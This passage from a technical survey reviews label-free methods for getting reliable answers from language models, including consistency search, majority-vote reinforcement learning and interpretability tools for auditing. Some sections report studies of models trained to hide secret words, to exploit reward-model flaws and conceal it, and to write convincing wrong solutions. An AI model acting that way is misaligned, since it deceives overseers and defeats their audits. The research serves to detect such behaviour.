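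They tried to reproduce ICM's smaller results with the published code, after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the blog task, it reached about 65 per cent, then slowly fell to 60 per cent. Other researchers reported similar problems to them.

Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak required the correct answers. An overseer could include her 200 checked answers in the search, hide their labels from it, and stop when accuracy on them falls. This would protect her from a general collapse in accuracy. It wouldn't help if the labels for the hard answers went wrong while those for the easy ones stayed right.

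These experiments used data with about equal numbers of true and false claims, objective answers, and no property more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues found that performance fell significantly without these conditions.

### Coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like these work. (Tianyi Qiu also led the work on peer prediction.) They define the coherence of a set of answers as

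coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

Assuming the order of the answers doesn't matter, this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the set, so coherent answers compress well. ICM's mutual predictability instead measures how well the model predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

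To find coherent sets, the researchers use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and samples a new answer given the current answers to the rest. They relate three existing methods to this procedure:

- In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and respond to each other. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is this correct?" and "Why is this incorrect?". The equivalence is exact, but it covers a debate without a judge, so nothing in it decides which side is right.
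- Bootstrapping approximates the same distribution of answers when the sampling is close to the model's ordinary probabilities. The approximation gets worse as the sampling concentrates on the most coherent sets.
- ICM pursues a closely related goal.

One of their examples shows that the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate. Suppose a model has to guess which sauces someone uses on burgers and on fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, at 0.3 against 0.175 for each other pair. But mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a total probability of 0.35. Choosing them would get 35 per cent of the individual answers right on average, compared with 30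 per cent for choosing mayonnaise twice. The most coherent answers have the best chance of all being right together, but other choices can get more individual answers right on average.

### The worst-case theorem

The central theorem concerns a setting with some labels. People know the correct answers to N questions drawn at random from the whole set. They then choose the set of answers with the best value of

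accuracy on the labelled questions − penalty

where the penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe the complete set of answers. That number depends on a prior, meaning a probability for every possible set. The theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy and shows that the limit is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution from which the true answers come. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior anyone can get, because it has learned from the most data.

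This limit applies only when the accepted chance of failure, δ, is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. Suppose the overseer's 1,000 answers take half a bit each, for a description length of 500 bits, and log₂(1/δ) is 5,000. With 200 labels, the theorem subtracts √(2 × 5,000 / 200) = 7.1 from an accuracy that cannot exceed 1. The remaining term adds at most about 1.4, so she learns only that her accuracy is above some negative number. The theorem also assumes that the labels are sampled at random, but hers all come from easy questions.

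Qiu and colleagues call the condition on δ a strong assumption, and note that raising a lower bound on accuracy doesn't make a method the best in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover using coherence alone, without labels. For that case, they conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretrained model already carries the information from its training examples.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a guarantee for a different kind of coherence, in which a model must give the same answer to equivalent questions. They make the smallest adjustment that achieves this, and show that it brings the model closer on average to an ideal coherent model. The adjustment can still make the model right less often. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 for one wording and 0.2 for another, the smallest adjustment, measured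 by squared distance, gives 0.4 for both. The squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but the model goes from one right answer to none.

### What the experiments leave open

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of related mathematics problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions became together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. This fits the earlier finding that small scorers can detect deception through peer prediction. GPT-5 was only following an instruction, so it is unclear whether honest solutions would still score higher if a model had learned to deceive in training.

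In another, Gibbs sampling raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. Taking the best round of each run, usually near the middle, gave an average of 45.9 per cent, but choosing that round requires labels, as it did with ICM. Meta reports 44.4 per cent for the same model with different prompts, so the method may mainly have recovered ability that a better prompt would also have recovered.

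The researchers did not compare coherence with other penalties given equal computing power, so the claim that it is the best choice is untested. They also did not test whether coherence leads to true answers on questions where most people are wrong.

Coherence can spread an unwanted style across a model's answers. In one test, researchers gave 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones to Claude 3.5 Haiku and resampled its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until a question about photosynthesis produced "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The emotional answers were in the minority at the start, so the most common style doesn't necessarily prevail. The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results.

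### When a shared error is more coherent than the truth

Qiu and colleagues reject the objection that their method would settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that a pretrained model has learned many facts that conflict with most falsehoods, which makes those falsehoods less probable. They require the true set of answers to be more probable under the model than an average set. But even then, a search without labels could end at a false set that is more probable than the true one.

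Suppose many of the overseer's hard questions depend on one standard contract clause, which most published texts misread. The model at first gives the misreading a probability of 0.9 and the correct reading 0.1. Once the first label has settled which reading applies, the model gives every further answer that fits that reading a probability of 0.98, whichever reading it is. The misreading therefore leads by log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits, however many questions about the clause the overseer adds.

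The correct reading can overtake the misreading only if some questions connect the clause to other facts that the model represents correctly. If the right answer to such a question has a probability of 0.95 given the correct reading and 0.5 given the misreading, it adds log₂(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.93 bits in favor of the correct reading, and four of these questions put that reading ahead. Coherence therefore helps most with errors that conflict with much other knowledge, and an overseer would do well to include questions that could expose such a conflict. On the clause questions alone, ICM would score the two readings equally, because it predicts every label from all the others. The result could then depend on which labels the search tried first.

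Qiu and colleagues point out that false ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, have usually been exposed when they conflicted with new observations. A search over a fixed set of questions provides no new observations.

ICM's success on TruthfulQA gives no evidence about how it would handle errors that reference works share. The benchmark consists of questions that many people get wrong, but those beliefs could be labeled as misconceptions only because better-informed people had already corrected them. A pretrained model's training data probably includes many of the corrections, so the model can separate the myth from the accepted answer by recognizing the answer a careful reference work would give.

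Moral questions raise the same difficulty. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found that ICM's labels agreed with a large collection of everyday moral judgements at least 81 per cent of the time on all four models they tried. The collection records what paid participants thought, so a model that reproduced a prejudice common among them would score higher. The paper also tested ICM on 8,094 statements that people of a given group have a given right. Its failure rate was 4.1 per cent, against 12 per cent for the pretrained models alone. The benchmark counts every denial of a right as a failure, even when the statement is about how the world is rather than how it should be, so a search that collapsed into labelling everything "True" would have scored perfectly.

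## Reinforcement learning rewarded by majority vote

Labels that a model generates for itself can also serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model usually attempts each problem several times, and a program compares the final answers with an answer key. Training then makes the attempts that match the key more likely and the others less likely. In the version without an answer key, the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it.

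*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) developed versions of this method. *TTRL* trains the model on the same questions it has to answer, so an overseer could use the method directly on her 800 hard questions. A vote compares only answers to the same question, whereas coherence optimization looks for answers that fit together across questions.

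### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. If the model doesn't subtract those 6, it gets 53.

Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts, which leaves each attempt's advantage. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.)

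| Case | Answer | Attempts | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 47 | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| | 53 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| | 46 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Shared error | 53 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| | 47 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| | 46 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

In the first case the vote assigns the same rewards as the answer key would. In the second it rewards the five attempts that did not account for the overlap and penalizes the two correct ones.

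Sampling more attempts makes the second case worse. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the wrong one 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 9 attempts is wrong about 73 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to random sampling from the error due to a model favouring the wrong answer. Extra attempts reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer, and without outside information nobody can generally tell that it does.

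Training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the share of attempts that would give the majority answer if the model fully adapted to one round of votes:

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the current share, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a share of 5/8 becomes 0.82, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. A model that gave the majority answer five times in eight comes to give it almost every time, whether that is the correct answer, 47, or the wrong answer, 53.

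### Gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with an answer key. On three sets of competition problems, the vote-trained model at first matched or exceeded the model trained with the answer key. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, because its attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The researchers tried many settings and five kinds of label-free reward, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps.

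A model can end up earning full reward without attempting the problems. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the different final answers in each batch and found that the number dropped as accuracy collapsed. Eventually the model gave the same answer to every problem, even across batches.

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. repeated the training with between 32 and 16,384 problems, each time for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest set about once, so repetition alone can't explain the collapse.

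Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model. Each problem has a parameter of its own, and all the problems share another parameter that pushes every answer the same way, such as a general preference for one number. With N problems, each individual parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects the signal from all of them. A small shared bias grows for as long as the model is undecided on many problems, and a larger set takes longer to settle. Collapse begins at roughly

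critical number of problems = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with one set of values, the critical number was about 536. Above it, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent while the reward approached its maximum.

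Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. The model never collapsed when its design prevented all the answers from shifting together, and collapse returned when Ding restored a shared shift. This supports the explanation, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Predictions made from the network before training also underestimated how often it would collapse.

### How correct answers disappear

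Average accuracy can hide what happens to individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each problem through training and found that 44.5 per cent were already solvable and stayed that way, 21.6 per cent got worse, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved.

The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was damaged most. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it got worse at 53.8 per cent and newly learned 0.2 per cent. Among the problems that got worse or were always wrong, the correct answer initially won about 58 per cent of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken the lead, the correct one rarely regained it. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8 per cent of problems.

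These figures probably overstate the loss. The Llama model's overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, which could not have happened if 53.8 per cent of the problems had ended with no correct attempts. Either the model still answered many of those problems correctly on some attempts, or the accuracy figure comes from an earlier point in training.

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that requires no labels. It tends to rise while answers are competing and to fall before accuracy drops. An overseer could measure it on her 800 questions, but it also falls when the model settles on right answers, so she could use it to detect when the votes had settled but not whether they were correct.

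### Why wrong votes can still help

One experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They picked 32 problems on which the model's initial vote was almost always wrong and trained on those votes. After 100 steps, the votes on these problems were never right, yet accuracy on other competition problems had improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's weights. The program adds up the gradients from a batch of problems before it changes the weights, so in their experiments a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the weights the same way. Suppose 64 votes in a batch are wrong and each adds an error of size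 1. The errors add up to about √64 = 8 if they point in unrelated directions, but to 64 if they all point the same way.

The researchers compared the combined gradients from votes and from true labels, using the same attempts. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction in all five models. The researchers then changed some of the true labels and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped at random, agreement stayed at about 1. Flipping the same proportion by a shared rule, which targeted long correct attempts and short incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. At 31 per cent, the shared rule gave −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right direction. For much the same reason, weak teachers do more harm with systematic mistakes than with random ones.

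Vote-based training also corrected the majority answer on some problems that the model had not trained on. Of 66 hard problems where the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But training with true labels helped more, raising the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote on the full test set from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for vote rewards.

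The training runs used only one Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen models generalized from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where they had relevant pretraining. Llama models did not generalize, and neither did Qwen models on graph problems.

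### How the findings fit together

Early in training, a model's wrong votes mostly have unrelated errors, so their effects largely cancel out and the correct votes determine how the model changes. The model improves, even on problems it has not seen. On the training problems, each round strengthens the leading answer, and correct answers in the minority disappear. If the model then develops a habit across problems, such as favouring one number, the effects of the wrong votes no longer cancel out and accuracy collapses. With a small set of problems, the answers stop changing before such a habit can develop.

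This account is plausible, but nobody has followed one model through all of these stages. Wilson and colleagues analysed only about 20 steps, during which the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Training on wrong votes may improve a model on other questions, but that is little help to the overseer. She wants the answers to the 800 questions she is training on, and training entrenches a wrong majority answer on those. The votes may also share an error across her questions, such as the misread contract clause, and would then push the model in a common direction, much like labels flipped by a shared rule.

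She would at least want to stop before a collapse. He et al. propose measuring how many steps a model lasts before collapsing to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning, and say that this needs no labels. However, they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the vote-based rewards are accurate, and calculating that requires true answers.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, showed more directly that wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, then repeated the training without the wrong votes. The first runs improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the second runs stayed stable. But leaving out the wrong votes is not a practical fix, because identifying them required the true labels, and anyone who had those labels could train on them directly.

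### Three repairs

In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer. A program translates the problem and that answer into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the attempts that gave this answer get the reward. Across three models, this did about as well on single attempts as training with an answer key. The method requires a problem that can be stated formally and a translation that preserves its meaning. For problems that a program can test but not prove, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers.

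When no proof turns up, Chen and colleagues penalize the majority and compare the remaining attempts with one another:

reward for a minority attempt = α(z − average z) + cα²

reward for a majority attempt = −cα + cα²

Here α is the majority's share of the attempts, z is the share of the other minority attempts that give the same answer as this one, and c sets the penalty. With c = 0.1, the shared-error case gives −0.02 to each 53, +0.14 to each 47 and −0.17 to the 46, which favours the right answer. But the search can also fail when the majority correctly answers 47, and then each 47 gets −0.02 and each 53 gets +0.14. The fallback lets training continue without rewarding an unproved majority, but it cannot identify which minority answer deserves the reward.

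Wang, Lu and colleagues propose CARE, a method that uses two small classifiers to choose which problems to buy true labels for on a limited budget. The first estimates whether a vote is reliable, using the model's activations, the length of its attempts and the spread of its answers. The second estimates how much a true label would change the advantages on the doubtful problems. Developers buy labels where the expected change is largest, keep the votes that look reliable, and discard the rest.

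In the shared-error case, a true label would change the eight advantages, after division by the standard deviation, by a combined distance of about 5.3. If all eight attempts had been wrong, the distance would be about 2.8, because the label would cancel the false reward but there would be no correct attempt to reinforce. With labels for 20 per cent of the samples, CARE consistently beat majority voting and substantially narrowed the gap to full supervision.

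CARE could suit an overseer who can pay experts to answer some of her hard questions. But it buys labels for votes that already look doubtful, so when the model is confidently wrong, the vote can look reliable and stay in the training data unchecked.

Ye and colleagues still reward agreement, but they prevent training from directly changing the probability of the tokens in the final answer. The model can then raise its reward only by changing the reasoning before the answer, which makes it harder to learn to give the same number for every question. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer, and adjust these shares by having the model answer again after reading pairs of attempts. The table gives average scores in per cent over nine benchmarks.

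| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Answer updates blocked | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

These are good results for a method that needs neither labels nor a checker, although the other changes may account for some of the improvement. But the method doesn't correct shared errors. In the second case above, before any adjustment, an attempt that gives 53 gets a reward of 5/8 and one that gives 47 gets 2/8, so training strengthens the reasoning that leaves out the overlap.

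Blocking updates is the only one of these repairs that an overseer could use on an unverifiable task. A formal proof would make the task verifiable, and she can't buy a label that nobody can work out in time. She could block updates only if the task has short final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most research reports and legal opinions. Doing so might prevent a collapse into one repeated answer, but it would give her no more reason to believe the majority answer.

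## Describing a model's internal features without answer labels

The overseer could examine how the model arrived at its 800 hard answers instead of trying to judge which are right. Activation patching can show her which components produced an answer, but it doesn't describe what they represent. Several newer tools are meant to describe this in words, and none requires the correct answer to the question under study.

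### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the activation and b is a constant. The directions d are the same for every text, while the strengths f change from text to text and are mostly zero. Researchers call the directions features. A typical training loss is

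loss = ‖a − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the last term penalizes using many features at once.

This loss doesn't depend on labels, but training doesn't name the features. A person or a language model has to name them afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can fit those texts well and still describe something that only happens to accompany the feature. The name may then fail on other data.

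### Removing features that should not matter

In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing, using a method called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

1. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted gender as well as they fitted profession.
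2. Using only these biographies, they found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's output.
3. A person looked at what activated each feature and judged that 55 of them concerned gender.
4. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.

On a balanced set of biographies, the original classifier's predictions agreed with the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and with their profession 62 per cent of the time. Removing the 55 features raised its accuracy for profession to 89 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original biographies, with the features still removed, raised it to 93 per cent, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

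The repair needed no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors, which the researchers used only to measure the result. Instead, a person supplied the knowledge that gender was irrelevant to the task. The sparse autoencoders were trained on general text that probably included male nurses, so the method probably had some indirect help from unlabelled examples. Marks thought the original biographies would have been enough, because a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognize. Those biographies could not rule out a feature for "female pronouns that refer to a nurse", but that would be an odd thing for a model to represent.

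The overseer could do the same with a truth probe fitted on her 200 checked answers. If the probe relied on features for a confident tone or a long answer, she could remove those features.

Marks expected the method to fail at a harder and more important task: distinguishing a classifier that detects whether a statement is true from a human simulator, which detects whether it is "true according to smart humans". Someone would have to recognize the human simulator's features as the wrong ones. But people name features by looking at the texts that activate them, and among texts that people can judge correctly, the same ones would activate both kinds of feature. Telling the features apart would therefore be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

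Marks proposed studying what a feature does inside the model, including which other features affect it and which it affects. For example, a feature for the questioner's intelligence might reasonably influence how the model words an answer. If it influenced which answer the model gave, the overseer would have good reason to suspect a simulator. SHIFT succeeded because anyone can distinguish gender from profession, so its success is little evidence about cases where the right and wrong features look alike.

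### Asking a second model about the activations

Reading features one by one is slow. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt instead trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks.

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h:

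new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added part the same length as h. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text, without seeing what the examined model read or wrote.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a model's instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | Answers generated by a language model that knew the instructions |
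| Seven classification datasets | "Is this statement true?" | Existing labels |
| Predicting nearby text | The 12 tokens before these activations | The text itself |

Of the three tasks, only the last needs no labels. An overseer who asks an oracle "Is this answer true?" is therefore using something close to a supervised truth probe, with the same uncertainty about whether it works on harder questions. Oracles are more interesting when she asks about something the training data had no labels for.

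Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it had to generalize to these models. Labels still played a small part, because the researchers wrote two versions of each question and used a validation set to choose the better one.

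An oracle can also get the right answer by inferring the nearby text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to discourage this. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer depends only on what the second part says, so nobody has to know whether the reasoning was sound. With this and other changes, oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though Bauer and colleagues say they still hallucinate frequently.

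### How confident the oracle should be

An overseer needs to know how far to trust an oracle's fluent answer. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared several ways to produce a confidence score on the secret-word task, using 20 possible words and four oracles. The table gives the range across the oracles for three of the methods.

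| Source of the confidence score | Answers correct (%) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy (points) | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65 | 8–13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 free answers | 22–43 | 6–18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number the oracle writes when asked | 22–43 | 56–78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The written number is useless, as one oracle gave "100" almost every time. Listing the candidate words helps so much because most of the wrong answers given without a list were not candidates. The oracle wrote generic words, "secret" or "password", instead. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word scored highest once those generic words were excluded.

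An overseer can easily list the candidate answers to a yes-no question, but not to an open one such as "What is this model trying to achieve?" Torrielli and colleagues call the case with neither candidates nor labels the hardest and, for auditing, the most important. The overseer can still use agreement among free answers to decide which to check first. If she guesses at a list of candidates, the method will pick one even if the right answer isn't on it. The experiments always included the right word, so they don't show how confident an oracle would be when every option is wrong.

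Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by whether repeated samples agreed. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. Among cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but these made up only 19.4 per cent of all cases. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the right answers. Like any majority vote, it also keeps wrong answers when most samples make the same mistake.

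### Words an oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact secret word 94 per cent of the time from models that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. The rate was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model hiding one of those words tended to miss that word and find the other.

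A linear probe could still read the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The training therefore seems to have changed what the oracle outputs rather than what it represents.

The study covers five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse outright. Even so, it suggests that overseers can't safely assume a model has no secret just because an oracle doesn't report one. An overseer who tested the "leaf" oracle on other known secrets would see reasonably good results, with no sign that it had learned to leave out one word. Training the oracle on the original model avoids the problem in this study, but that requires a version from before the model learned the secret.

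### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to think of a question before an oracle can answer it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method, developed at Anthropic, works like an ordinary autoencoder except that the code in the middle is English text:

1. The model under study processes some text, and the program saves one activation.
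2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. A shortened third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an activation.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer this output is to the saved activation, and the reconstructor trains to bring it closer.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

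fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.2, the fraction is 0.75. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward uses no labels, either for whether an answer is true or for what an activation contains. But training on the reward alone was unstable, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to imitate descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude pieces of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer therefore starts from another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

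The descriptions have already helped researchers find a training data problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. It is unclear what question they could have asked an oracle to find this problem.

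In a more formal test, AI agents had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool, but without access to the training data, found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

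Prior knowledge helped with this result, though. The researchers normally described activations from about two-thirds of the way through a model. For this test they chose an earlier layer, where previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from the later layer mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer.

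In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) offer a partial remedy by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. On most of their tests, this worked about as well as the single-layer version or better.

### Descriptions that are useful and mostly wrong

Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, meaning their descriptions include invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text the examined model had read. In each of the four publicly released systems they tested, the text did not support or contradicted more than 75 per cent of the claims. One text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names "Kristopher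 Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The same descriptions were informative enough that a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, a description might be right that a text is about Korean royal history but wrong about its source.

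Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward makes this unsurprising, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Their example is a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second part were false, that would affect the reward only as far as the different wording changed the reconstruction.

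Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, have evidence that the reward favours truth to some extent. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the effect was noisy, and false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. They tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning, which overseers most want to know about and can least easily check.

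Lek and colleagues show that a correct and informative description can also earn no reward. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor still has to choose one direction. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 or 4 with equal chance, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description adds nothing to the reward.

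An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could plausibly be "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to show that it is "right". The table shows the percentage of claims that the text did not support.

| Model | Released system | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
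|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

This is a clear improvement with little loss of useful information, but most claims are still unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the descriptions, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. A short phase of this at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions had fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. They instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the method corrects only claims that an overseer could have checked herself.

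### When more training makes an audit worse

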